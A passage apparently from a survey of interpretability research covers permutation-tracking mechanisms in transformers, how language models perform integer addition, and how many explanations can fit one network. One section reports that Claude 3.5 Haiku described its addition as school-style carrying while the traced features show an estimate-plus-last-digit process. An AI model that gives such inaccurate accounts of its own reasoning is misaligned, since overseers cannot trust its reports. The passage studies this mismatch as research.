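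Li and colleagues emphasise that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence. A network running the associative algorithm must show the doubling pattern, but any other method that gathers information over windows of doubling length would show it too, even if it stored only partial information about each block instead of the exact product. Li and colleagues expect the real mechanisms to be more complex and to depend on input features that the idealised algorithms leave out. A stricter test would exchange the stored product of one block between two sequences and check that the answer changed exactly as the algorithm predicts.

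### Parity heads and a triangular prism

Parity-associative models contained attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations. The researchers scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The two highest-scoring heads scored 90 and 86 per cent in a model trained on S<sub>3</sub>, and 84 and 81 per cent in one trained on S<sub>5</sub>. In the associative models, the highest average score was 6 per cent. Such heads provide the information needed to count odd permutations. The networks that multiply only two permutations needed just a few sign neurons for parity, but here the count can reach 100.

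In the associative models, by contrast, the strongest attention connections leading to the final answer formed a rough tree, with wider gaps between positions in later layers. Some branches crossed or duplicated one another, perhaps because several trees overlapped. This evidence is weaker than the patching results because the pattern depends on which connections the researchers discarded.

In parity-associative models of S<sub>3</sub>, the internal vectors for the six states formed a triangular prism, with the three even states at the corners of one triangle and the three odd states at the corners of the other. The direction between the triangles therefore encoded parity, and the position around each triangle encoded the parity complement.

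The pairs joined by these edges varied between models. In one pairing that Li and colleagues describe, both states in each pair have the third item in the same place, so the pairs are cosets of a two-element subgroup. All six possible ways to pair the three even states with the three odd ones produce cosets of some two-element subgroup, so the resemblance to the coset structure in the one-step permutation networks is not independent evidence for that structure.

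The representation of S<sub>5</sub> was less tidy. In one model, the researchers found parity along one direction and four clusters across two others. The clusters corresponded to the position of the first item, with the fourth and fifth positions sharing a cluster. These three directions could not distinguish all 120 states, so the model must have used others too.

### Longer sequences

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 permutations they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which it dropped below 98 per cent. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity dropped at the same length, while in parity-associative models, predictions of parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than predictions of the full state. Associative models were generally more accurate on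 long sequences.

A network can still get the parity right after it has lost track of the full state, because parity depends only on the number of odd permutations, not their order. An associative model gets the parity from the state, so it has no separate count to use if the state is wrong.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, extended this explanation to other groups. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on sequences of 100 group elements. The models tracked the exact state for a short stretch. After that, most could identify only a class of possible states and guessed almost evenly within it. The class was usually the most specific one that does not depend on the order of the elements. For S<sub>4</sub> this is the parity, which leaves 12 possible states, so the expected accuracy is one in 12. A<sub>4</sub>, the even permutations of four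 items, has three such classes with four states each.

| Group | States | States left once order is lost | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 8 | 8 | 1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| S<sub>3</sub> | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A<sub>4</sub> | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.0% |
| S<sub>4</sub> | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S<sub>5</sub> | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

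For the permutation groups, accuracy was measured only in cases where the model had the right class. On A<sub>5</sub>, where losing the order leaves all 60 states possible, the models did no better than chance.

Zhang and Li also proved that a model that ignores order can hardly do better. If f states remain in each class and the inputs are random, the best possible accuracy after t steps exceeds 1/f by at most

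(1 − 1/f) × √((t + 3) / 2<sup>t+1</sup>)

For S<sub>3</sub> after 17 steps, this is less than 0.6 percentage points. In 28 runs, shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the models' predictions once the sequence was longer than they could track exactly.

Even after five million updates, one transformer tracked S<sub>4</sub> exactly for only nine steps. The larger models of Li and colleagues did far better. Depth may be part of the reason, since four layers that combine permutations in pairs can handle at most 16 of them. Zhang and Li suspected that training signals also cancel out, because examples favouring one member of a class are balanced by examples favouring the others. They observed this cancellation, but changing the training signals did not extend exact tracking, so it is unclear whether the cancellation limits it.

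Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity alone and found that accuracy fell on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of ones. They suggest that these networks count the ones and then convert the count to odd or even, which fails for counts that were rare in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, had perfect accuracy in the same tests. It can flip a single stored value whenever it reads a one, so it doesn't need to keep a count.

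### What decides which mechanism a model learns

The two mechanisms are distinguishable early in training, because associative models improve on states and parities together, while parity-associative models learn the parity over the whole sequence before they learn the state. Li and colleagues also trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five handled sequences of 25 permutations perfectly, and the mechanisms became distinguishable only at length 50, when two models turned out to be associative and three parity-associative.

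The difference appears early, so the researchers classified the models in their larger comparison after 10,000 training steps. They judged each model by how its accuracy on states and parities changed with sequence length. The proportions below therefore rest on these accuracy patterns, not on full patching and probing results for every model.

Which mechanism a model learned depended much more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative mechanism if they started from random weights.

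The researchers could also steer models towards either mechanism with an intermediate task. Training models first on parity alone made them parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Penalising models for failing to represent parity in an early layer had the same effect.

To produce associative models, they used artificial documents whose "words" were the six permutations of S<sub>3</sub>. Each document mixed four topics that favoured different words, and the model had to predict the next word. Models that started from random weights always became associative after this training, and a second set of topics gave the same result. Training on completely random words did not affect the choice of mechanism, so the effect was not due to extra training alone. The effect is still puzzling, because word order doesn't matter in these documents,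 just as it doesn't matter for parity.

### Recurrent networks and other architectures

Parity can be tracked both by a network that reads one step at a time and by an associative algorithm, but some partial information is useful only to the first. Suppose the network tracks only the place of item A. If A is second and the next permutation moves the second item to fifth place, then A is now fifth. This doesn't work when combining blocks. If the first block moves A from first place to third, the network needs a record of where the second block moves the third item, but it has only recorded where that block moves the first.

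Zhang and Li found the same division in trained networks. In their survey of standard transformers, every class the models tracked was a coset of a subgroup whose cosets can be multiplied together, as those for parity can. Recurrent networks also went through stages in which they tracked cosets that can't be multiplied this way. On A<sub>5</sub>, all six networks in the main analysis went through a stage in which they tracked the places of two items, which divides the states into 20 classes of three. They were right about a third of the time at this stage, and all later learned to track the state almost exactly.

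In four of these networks, the average internal vectors for the 20 classes lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each new permutation rotated the corners into one another. The researchers took the part of the memory that held the class in one sequence and copied it into another sequence. Over the next 50 steps, 90 to 99.9 per cent of the predictions followed the copied class. This tests the explanation more directly than a probe could, because the copied class had to change correctly with each new input.

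Some architectures have the structure that the associative algorithm needs built in. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network designed around the associative scan, which is how that algorithm combines permutations block by block. After training on S<sub>5</sub> sequences of 4 to 18 permutations, the network kept a very low error rate in tests on sequences of up to 180. GPT-2 and Mamba, a recurrent network with simplified updates, did worse.

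*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) used records of a Python session in which variables swap values. Transformers learned to predict these records only if the text revealed the values often. Among the networks compared, only a version of DeltaNet, another simplified recurrent network, learned the task reliably. In the network analysed, one head consistently set the strength of its memory update to 2. At that strength the update is a reflection, as is swapping two items, so the head could carry out the sequential algorithm one swap at a time.

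### Tasks closer to natural language

Barrington's result shows that other tasks can be rewritten as permutation tracking, but not that language models rewrite them. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either mechanism to follow situations described in ordinary text. Many such situations are also easier to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) puts S<sub>5</sub> in the broadest of four nested classes. In a narrower class, each event writes a new value, as in "the key is now in the kitchen". A model needs only the latest sentence about the key to locate it. After "the people in the kitchen and the hall change places", the model also needs to know who was in each room before.

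Language models can avoid the limit on depth by writing out intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down each state and to favour recent positions. These models learned the sequential solution and stayed accurate on longer inputs. Writing out steps does not always work for current models on long texts. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten of them on documents describing 1,000 events in which rooms were swapped. With step-by-step reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, but five solved at most one.

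## Integer addition in language models: several pathways in one network

Unlike the models that tracked swaps, which learned that one task from a million examples, an ordinary language model learns addition from whatever sums occur in its training text. Three research teams have given different descriptions of how such a model adds two numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports many neurons that each apply one narrow rule. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports numbers arranged on a helix and a step that adds angles, like the Clock's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model made by the team's own company, Anthropic, estimates the size of a sum on one path and works out its last digit on another.

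| Study | Models | Numbers | Share of behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, including the answer | The circuit scores 0.96 for faithfulness, averaged over four operations |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | The helix recovers 86% of the effect of patching the first number in GPT-J |
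| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | No figure for addition |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they do not show which account is the most complete. In the first two studies, the model reads each number as a single token (a unit of text with its own embedding) and gives the answer as one token, so it has to produce all the digits at once.

### Neurons with narrow rules

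Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching on sums, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that the models got right. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign at the end of the prompt. The later MLP layers, which have the same role as the ReLU layer in the small networks, then build up the answer there. Probes could decode the answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model.

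The researchers scored this circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with averages, then comparing the correct answer's logit with the highest logit. A wrong answer can have a slightly higher logit than the correct one without lowering the score much, so a score of 0.96 does not mean the circuit gets 96 per cent of problems right.

The circuit needs only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later MLP layers. One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to a property of one input, such as the first number being even. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit slightly, and that logit ends up highest because more neurons raise it than raise the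 logit of any other number.

The researchers wrote down several types of rule after looking at the neurons, then used a program to match neurons to rules. A neuron matched a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicts, using a threshold of 0.6. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule. Because the researchers chose the rules by eye and the threshold was fairly loose, this figure is better evidence that the neurons have regular patterns than that these are the right rules for describing them.

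The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which had been 95 per cent, by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy did not collapse. When the researchers instead removed 25 neurons per layer, drawn from many of the rules that apply to a particular problem, Pythia-6.9B's accuracy fell close to zero. Removing randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy far less.

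In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 onwards, the final set of neurons built up gradually, and accuracy already depended on such neurons at step 23,000. Unlike the circular mechanism, which replaced memorised answers during grokking, these rules did not replace an earlier method.

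### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way a model represents a number. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the vectors also changed steadily along one direction. The researchers combined these patterns, and a wave of period 100, into one formula:

helix(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

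C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, and here four circles share one line. Networks trained on modular addition learn more or less random frequencies, but these periods suit numbers written in base ten. The period 100 was included partly for that reason.

To test the formula, the researchers took the vector it gives for the first number and patched it into a run that began with a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the sum for the patched-in number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for its nine leading principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

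The table shows how adding angles would work for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The helix's linear component can distinguish 95 from 195. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. With all but 1 per cent of its neurons fixed at their average values, the model still got 80 per cent of the test sums right. When fitted waves replaced the inputs to the remaining 1 per cent, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

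Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the middle layers turn two helices into one. This leaves the case for the Clock incomplete, because the Pizza also ends with a point on a circle at the angle for a + b. Their evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum recovered less of the effect of patching, and they suspect that this model also uses other methods.

A helix may be useful because it tolerates noise. The researchers fitted a straight line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions along this line gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself.

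### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a replacement model, a second network that approximates Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and many are easy to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by changing the features in the original model.

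For 36 + 59, the rough path contains a feature for adding something near 57. This feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and then to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

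The estimate of 92 already reflects the full size of both numbers, so choosing the nearest number with the right last digit also determines the tens digit, without any step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than five. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85 instead of 95.

The step that combines 6 and 9 is like an entry in a memorised addition table. A single neuron adds a value that depends on one number to a value that depends on the other, and responds if the total is high enough. It therefore could not respond to all pairs that sum to 5 and only those. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these two pairs use the same four values and so have the same combined total. The network can avoid this by detecting particular pairs of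 digits first and pooling the results in a later layer.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the paths do not match the diagram exactly.

The lookup feature was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers give the year of publication when added to 1959. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the same job in different contexts, but weaker evidence of how much of the model's addition the two paths explain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter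 of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### The model's description of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer to this longer prompt and found the same features as before.

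The description is partly right, since the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But none of the traced features corresponds to the carry, and the description omits the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that add come from a separate process of adjusting weights. This is a single prompt, and an incomplete trace can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere in the network. The example still shows that a fluent, mathematically correct explanation is poor evidence of how a model got its answer.

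### Whether the accounts conflict

The first two accounts disagree even though both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and much of the disagreement comes from the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model stores numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what makes individual neurons respond. If a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 that peaks when a + b ends in 5, a program that matches neurons to rules would probably label it as a neuron for sums ending in 5. A neuron whose input is a wave of period 100 would look like one for a range of sums. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the work in a similar way. The fast waves correspond to the path for the last digit, and the slow wave and the line correspond to the path for rough size.

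*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) connects the accounts more directly by searching Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of feature that Anthropic had found with its replacement model. The search used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some single neurons tracked the units digit of the sum, and others tracked its tens digit. These neurons also contributed to the model's output, so the features are not just a product of Anthropic's method.

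The accounts translate only partly into one another. Fitted waves reproduced about three quarters of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, and waves describe these features poorly. The helix also covers a narrower range of numbers, since GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

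Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use the Clock. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Networks trained on modular addition also combine many neurons that each favour several wrong answers along with the right one, and researchers readily call the result an algorithm. But in those networks a short formula predicts nearly all the logits, and neither team has such a formula for a language model.

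Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, divide addition differently, into separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. They looked for neurons sensitive to one digit position and copied those neurons' activity from one sum to another. Copying the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 (which is 773) into 347 + 231 changed the answer from 578 to 573. Even models that read 347 as a single token processed its digits separately.

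This separation is only partial. In Llama 3 8B, copying changed only the intended digit in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15 and 33.5 per cent. The circuits were also large, including about 60 per cent of the neurons in an average layer of the smaller model. The main experiments used only sums without carries, in which each digit of the answer depends on its own column alone, so they cannot show how the columns affect one another. Baeumel and colleagues report from a supplementary experiment with Llama 3 8B that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

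### One faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

All these teams looked for one circuit that works across a whole set of problems. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this can hide the use of different mechanisms on different problems. The usual methods score each connection in the network by its importance on each example, average the scores over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked connections. If the network uses one mechanism on half the examples and another on the rest, averaging combines the two.

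To demonstrate this, Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding, the task of tracking which things belong together. For example, given that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model must output what box D contains. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5 per cent of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit removed.

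| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit. High scores on both tasks therefore do not show that the model uses one mechanism for both. Similarly, the addition circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found is highly faithful but could still contain several mechanisms.

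Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in features such as wording or number of items, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (who received the apple?) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
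| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that a model handles examples of one task in different ways. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. For instance, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work for sums of three. None of the five addition pairs failed in both directions, and all five came from a single model. The evidence that models use several mechanisms for addition therefore comes mainly from the studies of neurons and features.

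Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery as a remedy. The method groups examples in which similar connections matter, without using labels for the variants, and then finds a circuit for each group. In all seven of the clearest cases, the two variants ended up mostly in different groups. In four of these, the resulting circuits also clearly separated the variants, with each circuit working for one of them. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so the method is more useful for suggesting that mechanisms differ than for proving it.

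Studies of entity binding also show that the choice of examples can hide a mechanism. Earlier studies used short lists and concluded that models find an item by its position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that this positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of the list, and that models supplement it with two others. Given "Ann loves pie" and the question of who loves pie, a lexical mechanism finds Ann through the word "pie", while a reflexive one uses a direct pointer to Ann. In a study of nine models and ten tasks, a causal model that combines all three mechanisms agreed 95 per cent with the language models' next-word probabilities. Rai and colleagues saw a related effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

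### Carrying and order as approximate rules

In every exact method of addition, a column that reaches ten must carry one to the next column, and swapping the two numbers must leave the answer unchanged. Language models follow both rules only approximately, and their errors show where they deviate from them.

GPT-J's errors on two-digit sums mostly leave the last digit intact. Of its wrong answers, 45.7 per cent were too low by 10 and 27.9 per cent were too high by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were no more common when the units added up to ten or more, which suggests that missed carries don't cause them. The helix may explain the errors instead. If its four waves contributed equally to the logits, the correct answer to 36 + 59, which is 95, would score 4. The answers 85 and 105 would each score 3.81, because they match 95 on the three fast waves, while 94 and 96 would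 each score only 1.12. A little noise could therefore shift the answer by ten far more easily than by one.

Carrying is a separate difficulty when a model writes a long answer one digit at a time from the left, because the model needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Dividing these by 10 and 100 gives a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 for the hundreds, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

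If the estimate contains random noise with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit to the model's errors gave σ of about 0.05. A potential of 1.51 is then almost perfectly safe, while one of 1.95 goes wrong about 16 per cent of the time. The measured errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

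Interventions support this account. Pushing the model's final activity along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one changed the output digit, and borderline cases needed a smaller push. Probe results also suggest that the carry is the main weakness. Combining a probe's estimate of the column's own sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the true sum and a probe's estimate of the carry.

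Larger models make errors in the same places. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many errors involved a carry from a column that added up to 9 or a missing carry from one that added up to 10. The carry potential of these columns is within 0.1 of the threshold. For some models, failures at these columns were roughly independent, so a model that fails at each of n such columns with probability p gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 of these columns, so a 2 per cent risk at each would leave a 74 per cent chance of a correct answer.

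The other common error was misalignment, in which a model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The two types together made up 87.9 per cent of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The way a model splits numbers into tokens seems to contribute to misalignment. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to group digits in the same way, most often misaligned numbers by three places, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seems to read single digits, most often misaligned them by one. These models date from 2025, and later ones may add more reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most of the errors when it could run a short program.

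Misalignment errors also suggest that the order of the numbers can affect a model's answer. The feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds whichever digit comes first, as addition requires. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, both numbers had the same length, so a model that treated them alike would shift either one equally often. Every model except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the second number to the right, as though the first were longer. The researchers suggest this reflects a habit of putting the longer number first in written arithmetic. This evidence is indirect. Asking for each sum in both orders would show how often the answer changes.

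## Boolean functions: counting the explanations that fit one network

The two accounts of the permutation networks showed that more than one description can fit the same set of weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how far this problem extends. They trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and count those that passed the field's usual tests. The networks learned Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The main example was exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. For almost every network, more than one explanation passed the tests, so the explanation was not identifiable.

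### Copying an intermediate value between inputs

One way to compute XOR has two steps:

1. Compute P = A or B, and Q = not both A and B.
2. Return P and Q.

Using this algorithm to explain a network requires a map that specifies which neurons hold P, which hold Q, and what activity counts as 0 or 1. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under this map, changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

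Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. Suppose they run the network on (1, 1), record the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold P, and copy it into a run on (0, 0). The algorithm predicts the following:

| Run | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) with P copied from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

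The network should now output 1, although the correct output for both inputs is 0. If the chosen neurons held only the final answer, copying them would change nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs to test for each intermediate value.

### Two ways to search

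Méloux and colleagues compared two common research strategies. In one, researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly after they delete the rest. They then interpret the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and a threshold above which its activity counts as 1. Applying a neuron's gate to the values of the neurons that feed it must give the neuron's own value.

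The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A match counts as an explanation if its interchange intervention accuracy is perfect. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, both strategies produced many explanations.

| Strategy | What the researchers searched for | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits | 85 |
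| Circuit first | Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithm first | Algorithms | Both of the two they tried |
| Algorithm first | Sets of neurons that could hold the intermediate values | 159 |

### Rivals that differ only in name

These totals overstate the disagreement. For a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some of them conflict. One neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether zero, one or two of the inputs are 1. With a high threshold it detects that neither input is 1, and with a lower threshold it detects that the inputs are not both 1. Other interpretations agree on every neuron's value for all four input pairs and differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of values that never occurs. Grouping the interpretations by the values they assign reduces the 24 to six groups.

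The algorithm-first search has a similar problem. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted the second network, and together they could be mapped onto its neurons in 12 ways. One of the four is the two-step formula above, and another is the same formula with P and Q replaced by their opposites. "A or B" and "neither A nor B" contain the same information with 0 and 1 swapped, and copying activity between runs cannot show which label is right. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the 12 mappings reduce to six. Méloux and colleagues had meant to exclude such trivial variations.

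The remaining explanations still differ in substance. For example, two different neurons could each serve as "A or B", and both passed the test. The network was therefore not identifiable under these criteria, even though there were far fewer real alternatives than the total count.

### Network size and training

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The number of interpretations is a lower bound, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

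Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons available for each. The effect levelled off after four gates. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Noise in the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but increased the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

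To see whether the problem was limited to tiny networks, the researchers trained a larger one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

### When the map may be arbitrarily complex

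These searches required each intermediate value to have its own neurons. Larger networks often spread such a value over a whole layer, so researchers first convert the layer's activity into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back. They usually restrict the conversion, called an alignment map, to linear maps such as rotations.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The test therefore cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The proof assumes that no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, and that for any output, each layer has some activity that produces it. It also assumes that the inputs can be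 listed one by one, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's values.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's intermediate values, even if the network never does. If the activity in a layer identifies the input, a complex enough map can convert that activity into whatever intermediate values the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can convert the altered values into activity that makes the later layers produce the predicted output.

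The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a network had to decide whether two statements, "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal", are both true or both false. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fitted the early layers of a trained network better than the third. With non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. Even in a network with random weights, a complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

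The results for language models were more extreme. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, a model should predict "Juana". Only the two larger of the four Pythia models tested had learned this task. Yet with non-linear maps, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so the fit must have come from the map.

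Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again, provided that the network encodes the relevant quantities linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss quantities stored in other ways, but allowing any map lets them find whatever they look for. Linearity does not guarantee a unique explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations using even simpler maps.

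Two further checks can expose an overly flexible map. One is to test it on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed, so it had not captured a general rule. The other is to repeat the analysis on random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent emotional responses in a dead salmon. In the language model BERT, probes predicted a film review's sentiment better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

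### Separate groups of neurons in language models

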